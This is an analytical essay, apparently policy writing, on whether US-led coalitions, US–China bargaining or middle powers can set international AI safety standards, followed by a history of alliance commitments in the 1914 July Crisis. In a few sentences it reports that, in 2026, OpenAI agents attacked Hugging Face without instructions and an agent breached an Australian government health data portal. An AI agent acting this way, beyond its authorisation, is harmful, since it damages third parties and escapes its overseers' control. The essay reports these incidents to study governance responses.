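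Hassabis published the proposal in July 2026 and told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He sees it as a starting point for shared international standards. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the situation were serious enough.

His design requires less of China than Amodei's coalition does. A Chinese company could take the test without its government joining a bloc or changing a law. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why a company would do so and finds only one motive in the proposal, access to American customers. That access would matter to a company that sells AI services in the United States, but less to one that publishes its model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. A week after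 Hassabis's essay, Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported growing support for his idea alongside the stir over Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 is one of the strongest models with public weights, and an American border measure could not easily stop people from copying such a model.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for a US-led international forum that would certify countries. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares the forum with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Certifying countries could cover laboratories that never sell abroad, which a market test would miss, but it would require inspections that no government has to accept. The three executives' proposals differ in how much a rival state would have to concede, and those that require smaller concessions would cover fewer systems.

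### Standards that look like containment

A rival may conclude that the coalition's standard is meant to hold it back. This is an example of what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself can look to another like preparation for attack, and the other arms in response. In AI, the rival could respond by making its own chips, building a separate market and developing competing tests. Each would make staying out more attractive to the rival and so weaken the coalition's leverage.

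Amodei gives officials in Beijing good reason to suspect that his proposed coalition is meant to contain China. He writes that even if some countries do not join, the coalition would put democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. In *2028* (2026), his company, Anthropic, calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's.

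Critics objected to the idea from the start. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. The magazine Current Affairs calls Amodei's view of international relations, which sets good democracies against bad autocracies, "shockingly simplistic". In a letter to Singapore's The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser thinks it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but concedes that the study did not cover political leaders.

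There is less evidence about Beijing's reaction. ITPro reports that China had called for a global AI organisation open to all countries rather than one led by the United States. This is an objection to American leadership, and it does not show whether Chinese officials would reject the tests themselves. China proposed WAICO in July 2025, before Pax Silica existed and a year before Hassabis wrote his essay, so WAICO cannot have begun as a reply to either.

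Supporters can answer that China would have little reason to accept limits without pressure from the United States. They can also make the pressure look less like containment. Hassabis's rule, for example, would bind American companies as well as Chinese ones. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. Chinese officials would find it harder to dismiss guidelines they had helped write.

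I find joint drafting the stronger of these answers, but it changes the view considerably.

 If China writes half of the test, the coalition supplies the incentive to show up, and ordinary bargaining between rivals supplies the standard.

### Whether a leader still wants a deal

The argument that a lead provides leverage assumes that the stronger side still wants an agreement. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of IFP's proposals, argues that a longer American lead over China would allow more time to manage risks and give Washington more leverage in negotiations. But a lead also improves the leader's prospects without an agreement. Suppose a joint limit is worth 10 to each side, and that without one the leader expects 6 and the rival 8. Both prefer the deal. If tighter chip controls cut the rival's prospects without a deal to 4 and raise the leader's to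 11, the leader no longer wants the deal, even though the rival wants it more than before.

President Trump's remarks in September 2026 fit this pattern. He said that the United States was ahead of China, stressed the importance of staying there and added that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). Before meeting Xi Jinping on 24 September, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard, *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). The wording is vague, but it suggests that he does not plan to give up the US lead in exchange for a common standard.

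The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI that would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. But Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the negotiations had not included advanced chips, which he called "the crown jewels of American technology", according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

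Greer's position is a problem for the argument about conditional access. Withholding chips gives China a reason to accept a safety standard only if accepting it would restore access to them. If Washington intends to withhold them regardless, the controls may slow Chinese developers, but they offer China nothing in exchange for complying. Amodei's plan has the same weakness.

He would probably reply that a leader has its own reasons to want an agreement, because its own systems could cause the harm. He points to the July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He believes that an extra year or two for safety work, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk. But in Kumari's account, he acknowledges that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down alone. With an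 eight-month lead, they could slow by about eight months before China caught up, and a longer delay would require China to slow too. A three-year lead would let them take the full two years without China slowing too.

On this reasoning, the side that is ahead most needs its rival's cooperation when its lead is shorter than the time safety work requires. This claim is narrower than the idea that strength leads to agreement, and it holds only for a government that shares Amodei's estimate of the danger. Trump and Xi have both resisted calls to slow AI development.

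### Whether Pax Silica is such a coalition

Pax Silica has much of the leverage that these proposals call for. Its members include the leading makers of chips and chipmaking machines, as well as several large markets. But it has no safety standard to set as a condition of access to those chips, machines and markets. Its founding texts set no tests or limits, and three of the five working groups in the San Francisco Declaration deal with adoption or supply chains.

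So far, Pax Silica mainly promotes adoption and secure supply. It resembles the supply-chain half of Amodei's plan but lacks the safety half, and it is not an entente of democracies, since Qatar and the United Arab Emirates belong to it. Its record can show whether a coalition can organise suppliers, but not yet whether outsiders will accept safety tests to gain access, because no one has asked them to.

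Members would first have to agree on a test. The United States has pushed developers to submit models a month before release, while the United Kingdom tests them through its own AI Security Institute, as ITPro notes. If the United States created Hassabis's standards body and other members recognised its results, a developer could pass one test and sell in all their markets. That would give companies a commercial reason to comply, even if their governments disliked the coalition.

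The G7, a group of seven large democracies, may be a better place to start. At a 2026 meeting, the heads of AI companies offered its leaders a common framework for setting standards, in which companies and governments would share some of the oversight. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advises the leaders to accept, provided that governments and civil society also help write the standards and someone can enforce them. The G7 includes the American market and the largest economies of the EU, which already has a binding AI law. If a Chinese developer submitted a model for testing so that it could keep its customers in those markets, that would be the clearest evidence yet for this view.

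## The view that states can agree across bloc lines

If Chinese officials helped to draft a safety test, the agreement would depend as much on ordinary bargaining between rivals as on any coalition's strength. On the third view, such bargaining can succeed without either bloc changing, provided that governments on each side fear the same thing and can check enough of what the other does.

Supporters of this view disagree about who should negotiate. Some expect the United States and China to deal with each other directly. Others put more hope in middle powers, which influence AI through chips, capital, markets or law but do not lead in developing the most advanced systems. These states could carry proposals between the two countries, host their talks, or write rules that both American and Chinese companies have to follow.

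### Dangers that no ally can remove

Allies can help a government against a rival by sending ships or refusing to sell the rival chips, but they can do much less about an AI agent that ignores its instructions. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia's membership of Pax Silica and its defence treaty with Washington did not prevent the breach.

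American and Chinese officials describe similar fears. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that talks with China could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute, quotes Xi Jinping calling for measures "to forestall loss of control". But a leader can express these fears without accepting any limit on his own country's laboratories.

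A shared danger gives states a reason to agree only if each can reduce the other's risk. Suppose each of two countries has a 10 percent chance per year of a laboratory accident that harms both, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 19 percent. If one government halves the risk at home, the total falls to 14.5 percent, and if both do, it falls to just under 10 percent. Each government can achieve part of this reduction alone but needs the other to act for the rest.

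### The theory of superpower collusion

Some of the danger comes from third parties, and the best-developed theory of how rivals handle such a danger concerns nuclear weapons. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman try to explain how the Non-Proliferation Treaty could work. Scholars had offered two accounts. In one, the superpowers formed a cartel and imposed unequal rules on everyone else. In the other, states without nuclear weapons struck a grand bargain, giving up the right to build them in return for civilian nuclear help and a promise of eventual disarmament.

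Coe and Vaynman argue that neither account works without the other. Most states comply willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. A few want the bomb regardless, so the superpowers have to coerce them, which is feasible only if there are few such states. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich explains in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) that the theory uses the term "collusion" rather than "cooperation" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of certain other states.

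The superpowers have to act together for two reasons. One is that coercing every holdout may take more resources than the result is worth to a single superpower. Suppose that stopping the spread of a weapon is worth 6 to each superpower and that coercing one holdout takes resources worth 1. A superpower acting alone comes out ahead only if there are five holdouts or fewer. If the two share the burden equally, they each come out ahead with up to eleven holdouts, but not with twelve or more.

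The other reason is that if either superpower threatened a holdout, its rival could offer the holdout protection and gain an ally. Enforcement also affects how many holdouts there are. Hal Brands points out in the same forum that states show restraint partly because they expect the great powers to stop their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons. If that expectation fades, some states that complied willingly will reconsider.

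Coe and Vaynman's evidence includes a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. They also have an explanation for the timing. Until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting certain clients have nuclear weapons. Then newly nuclear allies proved hard to control, and both superpowers became more willing to make sacrifices for enforcement.

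Leopoldo Nuti, another historian in the forum, accepts that the superpowers colluded but doubts this explanation. He thinks they changed course because the Soviet Union had caught up and each could now destroy the other, and because Moscow feared a nuclear West Germany. He adds that both later tolerated proliferation when they had more urgent priorities. For instance, Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test, partly because a nuclear India might help balance China.

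This disagreement leads to different predictions about AI. If Coe and Vaynman are right, Washington and Beijing will collude once their own partners misuse powerful AI, which neither has experienced much so far. If Nuti is right, they will collude once they feel vulnerable themselves. The incidents of 2026 brought them closer to feeling that way, although the agents came from an American company and not from a rival's arsenal.

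For now, both leaders are spreading AI through their coalitions. To collude, they would have to agree on which capabilities are too dangerous to share and withhold those from allies as well as enemies. They could still share other capabilities, since a hospital can use a good diagnostic model without having one that helps people design a pathogen.

States that agree would also need few holdouts. It helps that companies in two countries build most frontier AI. But if developers can reach dangerous capabilities with less computing power each year, as Catalini and colleagues expect, more states and companies could become holdouts. And no government can recall a model's weights once a company has published them.

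The theory also applies much less well to loss of control than to the spread of weapons knowledge to non-state groups. In the nuclear case, the superpowers stopped others from getting weapons and kept their own, but preventing loss of control would require the leading states to restrain their own laboratories.

### Liu Chong's minimum framework

In September 2026, just after Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Liu Chong proposed that China and the United States start by developing a common language for AI risks, an easier step than joint enforcement. Liu directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. His proposal is summarised in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a report by 최 for the South Korean agency Newspim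 that credits the South China Morning Post.

Liu wants the two countries to develop a common language for AI risk that governments, companies and researchers can all use. It would let them answer three questions in the same way:

- How much autonomous behaviour makes a system dangerous?
- What behaviour by a model counts as a security incident?
- When should a developer slow or stop training?

He does not ask either side to adopt the other's industrial policy, or to share core technology or model parameters. He also advises against fixed red lines for now, because AI is changing too fast for anyone to say exactly where safety ends. He prefers responses that become stronger as the risk grows. The two governments would keep this minimum framework even if their technological rivalry got worse.

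An incident channel could hardly work without common terms. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. If American officials counted any unauthorised access by an agent as an incident, while Chinese officials counted only attacks that caused physical damage, each side could follow its own rules and still accuse the other of hiding incidents.

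Experts have already started defining AI terms. Tsinghua CISS, a university research centre in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, and each institution has published three reports on AI terms, according to the centre's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). Liu's plan would go further by requiring officials to use the definitions. The centre also suggests organising official talks around three groups of risks: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks.

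His third question is much harder than the other two. If both countries agreed to slow training once a model reached a certain capability, the leading country would reach that point first and have to slow down while its rival caught up. A government that worries about relative gains could accept a common definition of an incident and still reject a common threshold for stopping.

Liu also calls for closer supervision of frontier companies and wants American ones to lead in disclosing risks, because many of their best models are closed. The US government could reply that publishing model weights, an approach many Chinese companies favour, also carries risks.

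It is also unclear whether China would separate risk management from the technology race as fully as Liu suggests. Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cyber security, argues in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* that China and the United States should notify each other of major incidents, rehearse extreme scenarios and avoid dividing safety standards into camps. But Li also thinks healthy competition excludes cutting off the other side's supply chain, which would bring American chip controls back into the discussion.

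Many American proposals are about as cautious as Liu's. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wanted the leaders to work towards a common understanding before negotiating specific outcomes. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular contact between technical experts in government, with red lines only after the two sides have rebuilt some trust. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, one or two years of work is likely to produce several narrow arrangements rather than a single treaty.

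Some proposals go further than a common vocabulary. An adviser quoted by China Daily (2026) calls on the United States and China to align their safety standards for models that could affect cyber operations, biological research or military decisions. MIRI's *The Coalition* proposes an international halt to development toward superintelligence, probably led by the same two countries. A common vocabulary would be useful for a halt, but it would do little to make either government want one.

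### Resentful allies and unbound outsiders

A deal between the two leaders could anger the states they left out. A South Korean developer, for example, might learn that Washington and Beijing had agreed on a limit that applied to its next model. South Korea's government would have good reason to object, because it joined Pax Silica partly for better access to AI. The word "collusion" fits here too, because the leaders would be protecting themselves partly at their partners' expense.

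How much this matters depends on the deal. Partners would give up almost nothing under incident notification and could benefit from it, as Australia's experience suggests. They would give up more under a limit on model capabilities, but it could also reassure them that hostile neighbours would not get a dangerous model. Much the same assurance persuaded states to do without nuclear weapons. Washington could consult its partners before signing, although each round of consultation would give them another chance to ask for changes.

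A more serious problem is that a bilateral agreement would not bind a company in a third country, let alone a criminal group that had downloaded an open model. The usual reply is that two governments can start and then bring in the rest, as the superpowers did when they pressed other states to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For AI, the two governments could make access to chips or cloud computing depend on joining. That might work against a company that still needed to train a large model, but it would come too late to stop someone who already had one.

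Rivalry could also weaken the arrangement over time. In the forum in 2017, Julia Macdonald asked whether a rising China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that great-power competition is eroding even the nuclear arrangement. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the current relationship allows, though he still sees value in dialogue as a way to build confidence.

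Liu's proposal would discourage either side from leaving by keeping the framework so small that neither would gain much by doing so. This is a reasonable approach for notification and common terms, but it would not protect an agreement to slow down training, where the gain from leaving could be very large.

### Middle powers as go-betweens and rule-makers

Franklin (2026) favours giving middle powers a larger role. Writing in February, after President Trump had tried to take over Greenland, Franklin argued that the rift between Washington and Europe gave European governments more influence in Beijing. China had good reason to distrust the United Kingdom while it was closely aligned with the United States, most obviously in the AUKUS defence pact of 2021. Beijing might be more willing to listen to Britain or the EU if they were more distant from Washington.

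Franklin suggests two ways to use that opening. European governments could require every laboratory operating in their territory to meet safety duties, and companies would comply to keep their customers. They could also set up high-level arrangements for all sides to prepare for AI incidents and agree on early signs that the risk is becoming too great. The role of intermediary has a precedent in the Helsinki talks of the 1970s, when neutral states helped carry proposals between the blocs.

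Events have weakened part of this argument. The EU joined Pax Silica four months after Franklin wrote, and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. Chinese officials now have less reason to think that Europe is drifting away from Washington. The United States and China also agreed to hold their own AI dialogue, so they may have less need for a messenger.

Middle powers can do more than pass messages. They can test models, as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute does, and publish methods that others can copy. The Netherlands and South Korea control technology that frontier developers cannot easily replace. A government with a large market can pass laws that developers must follow to sell there. A state that belongs to both coalitions, such as Kazakhstan, can propose the same text to both, although it would need help to write a technical standard.

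### The EU inside Pax Silica

The EU has gone furthest in belonging to a bloc while making its own rules. It stayed out of Pax Silica at the launch in December 2025 (Yurieva, 2026, *Who moves next in the global AI race?*). In late June 2026, after disagreements with France, the member states' ambassadors authorised the European Commission to sign the declaration. The Commission presented membership as compatible with its technological sovereignty package, adopted a few weeks earlier, which included a second Chips Act.

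Yurieva, an independent researcher, expects the EU to stay in the coalition and keep working on AI regulation, an outcome she calls "managed duality". The *Pax Silica Declaration* does not prevent this, because it sets no rules for models. The EU also has not signed the San Francisco Declaration, which defines sensitive technologies.

An American company and a Chinese company that both sell a powerful general-purpose model in Europe must report incidents to the EU's AI Office under the same rules. They share a binding standard even though their governments have signed no agreement. This comes closer to an agreement across bloc lines than most summit declarations do, though the reports go to Brussels, not to Washington or Beijing, and the rule does not cover models kept off the European market.

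The EU's partners could still make its position uncomfortable. The AI Act fits badly with Jacob Helberg's advice to governments not to treat AI mainly as something to restrict, and Yurieva leaves open how the other members will come to regard Europe's dual role. Europe also depends heavily on foreign technology. By Yurieva's figures, European private equity and venture funds invested $6.21 billion in American AI companies in 2025, almost as much as the $6.8 billion they invested in European ones, while private AI investment in the United States came to $285.9 billion. Non-European companies own much of the new AI infrastructure in Europe.

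### Where middle-power leverage ends

Access to a market gives a government leverage only up to what that access is worth to a company. If a company earns 20 from customers in Europe and meeting European reporting rules costs it 5, it will comply. If Europe also made it delay a model's release everywhere, at a cost of 30, the company would do better to leave. The EU can therefore impose reporting, testing and documentation requirements more easily than it can slow the development of frontier models. It can also do little about a model that a laboratory uses only internally, outside Europe, to speed up its own research.

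Dependence on foreign technology also limits middle powers. A government that needs American chips, cloud services and models will hesitate to fine the companies that supply them. Washington has once cut off foreign users' access to two Anthropic models, and states that rely on Chinese models could face similar pressure from Beijing.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* describes one response to this weakness as the "Vassal's Wager", in which a state allies with a superpower and hopes that it will respect the state's sovereignty after winning the race. The paper instead proposes a binding agreement among middle powers that does not depend on either superpower cooperating at first. Twenty governments acting together would be harder to punish than one. But a group with members from both coalitions would have to stay together while the United States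 and China each offered its members better terms to leave.

Franklin concedes that the United States is the largest obstacle, noting that it declined to back an international AI safety report in 2026. He offers three replies. If China accepted some safeguards, safety-minded companies in the United States could more easily argue that such rules do not ruin competitiveness. Practical cooperation might also soften talk of a race. And an American president elected in 2028 might join rules that most other countries had already accepted. The last of these is plausible but slow, and it would come too late if the most dangerous systems arrived before then.

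### Accepting different rules

If neither the leaders nor the middle powers can produce one set of rules, governments could accept several and manage the differences. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that the pursuit of a single global system ended in 2025. The EU, China, American states and dozens of countries are writing incompatible rules, which the article does not treat as a failure. It predicts that the governance that matters will develop where people use AI, such as in banks, hospitals and city governments.

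This makes sense for many uses of AI. If France and Japan set different rules for AI in credit decisions, a mistake in one country mostly harms borrowers there, and each country can learn from the other. But the article is about adoption, and frontier risks are different. If one country allows the release of a model that helps people make a biological weapon, strict rules elsewhere offer little protection.

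Governments therefore need common rules only where harm crosses borders. Even there, they may not need identical laws, since they could recognise one another's test results or translate their incident reports into shared terms like those Liu proposes. Yurieva would prefer a single institution with shared principles and limits, because states that compete within one framework behave differently from states with rival frameworks. That may well be better, but governments would first have to agree on the limits that divide them.

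### Who would sign what

The two versions of this view lead to different expectations about whose names appear first.

| Kind of standard | If the leaders bargain directly | If middle powers take the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification and risk terms | Washington and Beijing sign; partners join later | Middle powers draft the text and invite both leaders |
| Testing and reporting duties for companies | National laws continue to differ | The EU and others legislate; American and Chinese companies comply |
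| Limits on dangerous capabilities | The leaders agree, then press their partners to follow | A group from both coalitions signs, at first without the leaders |

If this view is right, direct bargaining between Washington and Beijing should produce short texts before long ones and settle shared definitions before setting limits. Allies should play little part in the drafting. If the two governments agreed on terms but an ally's objection kept them from signing, the view that blocs narrow the range of possible agreements would explain the outcome better. If they stopped using an incident channel during a dispute over chips or Taiwan, that would count against Liu's claim that a minimum framework can survive rivalry.

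The case for middle powers depends more on what companies do. It would be stronger if American and Chinese developers filed the same incident reports in Brussels while their governments were still arguing. The EU could weaken it by relaxing its rules to stay on good terms with its Pax Silica partners, and so could developers, by keeping their best models out of Europe to avoid those rules.

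## Did rigid alliances close off bargaining before past wars?

People who distrust blocs often cite the summer of 1914. Europe's great powers had formed two groups, and less than six weeks after an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo on 28 June, five of them were at war. This is a stronger warning about rival coalitions today if the alliances left diplomats nothing to bargain over than if governments had room to bargain and chose not to use it.

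### Chain-ganging and buck-passing

Christensen and Snyder's *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990) describes two opposite mistakes that allies make. A state chain-gangs when it joins an ally's war because the ally's defeat would leave it exposed. It passes the buck when it leaves others to stop an aggressor.

Kenneth Waltz had traced both mistakes to multipolarity, a system with several great powers of similar strength. A state there cannot restrain a reckless ally by threatening to stay out of the ally's war, because losing the ally would cripple the state's own security. When there are only two superpowers, each can survive the loss of a small ally, and each knows that no small ally can confront the rival superpower alone.

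Waltz's theory could not predict which mistake states would make. Christensen and Snyder think it depends on whether leaders believe that attackers or defenders have the advantage. Suppose an ally is at war and would lose with probability *p* if it fought alone. Its defeat would cost its partner *L*, while joining the war at once would cost *C* and save the ally. The partner should join when

*pL* > *C*.

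If *L* is 100 and *C* is 40, the partner should join whenever *p* is above 0.4. Leaders who expect attackers to win quickly might put *p* at 0.7 and join, while those who expect defensive lines to hold might put it at 0.2 and wait. If the ally's defeat would mean a loss of only 10, as it might for a superpower, joining is never worthwhile.

Christensen and Snyder argue that leaders misjudged *p* before both world wars. Most leaders in 1914 expected quick victories, even though defenders had the advantage, because recent European wars had been short and armies with little civilian supervision favoured attacking. In the late 1930s leaders remembered the trenches and expected another slow war, but conditions had become much better for attackers.

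These beliefs changed how the Franco-Russian alliance worked, though its treaty stayed the same. France gave Russia very weak support over Bosnia in 1909, and Russia did little more for France over Morocco in 1911. French leaders then decided that losing Russia was more dangerous than fighting over a Russian quarrel in the Balkans. In 1910 Russian staff officers still refused to promise a hasty attack on Germany, but they gave way once they began to fear that France would collapse within weeks. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army was ready and lost a force of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

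Britain had the Channel and a strong navy, so it could risk waiting, and it made the most limited commitment of any great power in its group. This difference between Britain and its partners supports the theory better than the contrast between the two world wars does, because they faced the same enemy in the same crisis.

Looser commitments did not bring peace in the 1930s. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, Germany would have needed most of its army to defeat Czechoslovakia's 34 divisions, which would have left France with a seven-to-one advantage in the west. France did not fight, partly because Britain offered no help. Stalin also stayed out, expecting France and Britain to hold out for a long time. Their inaction let Hitler move against other countries one at a time.

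### What the treaties required

Some ties between the powers in 1914 were firm military alliances. Others were much weaker, and Russia had no alliance treaty with Serbia.

| Tie | What it required | Whether it applied in 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Austria-Hungary, 1879 | Help if Russia attacked either of them | Not when Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia |
| Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy, 1882 | Help for a member that two or more great powers attacked without provocation | Italy decided that it did not |
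| France and Russia, 1894 | An attack on Germany if Germany attacked the partner | Yes, once Germany declared war on Russia |
| Britain and France, 1904 and 1912 | Consultation in a crisis | It created no duty to fight |
| Britain and other powers on Belgium, 1839 | A guarantee of Belgian neutrality | Yes, after Germany invaded, though British ministers disagreed about how far it bound them |

Historians therefore have to explain why so many governments did more than they had promised on paper.

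### From the German assurance to the ultimatum

On 5 July an Austrian envoy brought a letter from Emperor Franz Joseph to Berlin. Kaiser Wilhelm II told the Austrian ambassador that Austria-Hungary could count on full German support against Serbia, even if serious European complications followed. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg confirmed this the next day. Historians call the promise the "blank cheque" because Germany gave it before knowing what Austria-Hungary would demand.

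The treaty of 1879 did not require this promise, since Russia had attacked no one. Germany made it to serve what it saw as its own interests. It feared that its one dependable great-power ally would decline, and some of its generals preferred to fight soon rather than after Russia had finished rearming. Chain-ganging partly explains the fear of Austrian decline, because German war plans sent most of the army west first, which made Germany more dependent on Austrian troops in the east.

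Nearly all the ministers who met in Vienna on 7 July wanted war with Serbia. István Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, objected that Russia might intervene. He asked for a diplomatic case and a last chance for Serbia to give in, according to a popular history of the crisis in Mental Floss. Count Leopold Berchtold, the foreign minister, turned this request into an ultimatum that he expected Serbia to reject, and Tisza changed his mind between 10 and 14 July. The only effective veto in these weeks came from inside the empire, and it delayed the war but did not prevent it.

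According to Mental Floss' *The Ultimatum Plan*, Berchtold and Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of the general staff, also wanted to prevent the other great powers from forcing Austria-Hungary into another negotiated solution, as they had at a conference in London the year before. In July 1914, Vienna was therefore deliberately trying to avoid negotiations over its quarrel with Serbia.

Austria-Hungary delivered the ultimatum in Belgrade at 6 p.m. on 23 July and allowed 48 hours for a reply, as LibreTexts' *The July Crisis* records. Vienna had waited until the French president was leaving St Petersburg, which made it harder for France and Russia to agree on a response. The ultimatum made about ten demands, including that Austrian officials take part in an inquiry on Serbian soil. No treaty or railway timetable required the short deadline, and Austria-Hungary's army would not be ready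 to invade Serbia for about two more weeks.

### Grey's conference and the "Halt in Belgrade"

Russia's ministers decided on 24 and 25 July to support Serbia and prepare for mobilisation. No treaty required this, so Russia must have acted in its own interests. It had retreated in earlier Balkan crises, and its ministers thought that another retreat would destroy its standing in the region. The alliance with France encouraged the decision, because French support made a firm policy less frightening. Serbia accepted most of the demands on 25 July but refused to give Austria-Hungary a role in the inquiry. Austria-Hungary broke off relations the same day.

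On 26 July 1914, Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, proposed that the German, French and Italian ambassadors meet him in London to find a settlement. France and Italy accepted. Germany refused on 27 July, saying that it could not bring its ally before a European court. The replies did not follow bloc lines, since Italy was Germany's ally, and Germany's treaties did not require it to refuse. Germany wanted Austria-Hungary to have its war with Serbia and hoped that the other powers would stay out.

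On 28 July Wilhelm read the Serbian reply and concluded that it had removed every reason for war. He suggested that the Austrians occupy Belgrade, just across the border, as a guarantee that Serbia would keep its promises, and then negotiate. This "Halt in Belgrade" might have given Vienna a visible success and Russia a surviving Serbia. But Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia the same day. That evening Bethmann passed on a weakened version of the idea and told his ambassador to avoid giving the impression that Germany wanted to hold Austria back.

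Grey proposed a similar plan on 29 July, after Austria had begun shelling Belgrade. He also warned the German ambassador that Britain might not stand aside if France went to war. Bethmann then changed course. Early on 30 July he pressed Vienna to accept mediation, protesting that Germany would not let an ally that ignored its advice drag it into a world war. Later that day General Helmuth von Moltke, head of the German general staff, urged Vienna to mobilise against Russia at once, and Berchtold reportedly asked who was in charge in Berlin.

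An earlier, more conditional German promise might have kept open the compromise that Bethmann now wanted. By 30 July he was asking Vienna to give up a war that Germany had already agreed to back. Germany had lost much of its influence over its ally by promising support unconditionally, as one would expect from Snyder's work on the alliance dilemma.

### Mobilisation and the wider war

Russian military planning reduced the remaining options. The government wanted to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary, but its generals warned that a partial mobilisation would disrupt a general one if Germany joined in. Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Wilhelm, and approved it again on 30 July. Much of the pressure for general mobilisation came from the timetable, although Nicholas's cancellation shows that a ruler could still stop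 the process for a day.

Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising, and declared war on 1 August. Mobilising and attacking were almost the same step for Germany, because its plan required troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days. If a timetable replaced a political decision at any point in this crisis, it was on the afternoon of 1 August, when a mistaken report from London suggested that Britain would keep France neutral. Wilhelm wanted to send the whole army east, but Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men.

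But the German general staff had written that timetable itself. Christensen and Snyder point out that Moltke's uncle, the elder Moltke, had planned a limited attack in the east and a defence in the west, which might have confined a war to Eastern Europe. Alfred von Schlieffen, one of his successors, thought France would easily overrun such a defence. He planned to defeat France first, so any war with Russia would begin in the west.

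The Franco-Russian treaty applied once Germany had declared war on Russia. France had ordered its troops to stay ten kilometres from the border and, when Germany asked whether it would remain neutral, said only that it would act in its own interests. Germany declared war on France on 3 August. French leaders therefore never had to choose openly between breaking the treaty and starting a war with Germany, though their earlier encouragement of Russia suggests they would have honoured the treaty.

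Italy declared itself neutral by 3 August. Its government argued that the alliance did not apply because Austria-Hungary had attacked Serbia without consulting Italy. Italy also wanted Austrian territory and had a long coast that the British navy could attack. Its treaty was loose enough to let it follow these interests. Romania, which had a secret alliance with Austria-Hungary, also stayed out.

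Britain could also have stayed out without breaking a treaty with France. In letters exchanged in November 1912, the two governments agreed to consult each other and stated that joint military planning did not commit either side to fight. The British cabinet was divided until 2 August, when it promised to keep the German fleet out of the Channel. Germany invaded Belgium on 4 August, and Britain entered the war that night. The 1839 guarantee of Belgian neutrality helped persuade hesitant ministers, but the government also feared a Europe under German control.

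Britain's case complicates the view that rigid commitments closed off bargaining. Bethmann pressed Vienna seriously only after Grey's warning, so a firmer British promise to France, made earlier, might have led Germany to accept mediation. It might also have made France and Russia less willing to compromise. The record is not enough to determine which effect would have been larger.

The idea that one ally dragged the others into war also fits the end of the crisis poorly. Austria-Hungary declared war on Russia on 6 August, five days after Germany had. Samuel Williamson, in *The Origins of WWI*, argues that the war happened because Serbia, Austria-Hungary, Russia and Germany decided that war, or the risk of it, was acceptable. Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, adds that the decision-makers in every power recognised the dangers.

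Jack Levy puts more weight on constraints. He concluded that the structure of power and alliances, the leaders' interests and their domestic problems had already made war likely by the day of the assassination. He thought leaders had limited room to manoeuvre, which shrank as the crisis went on.

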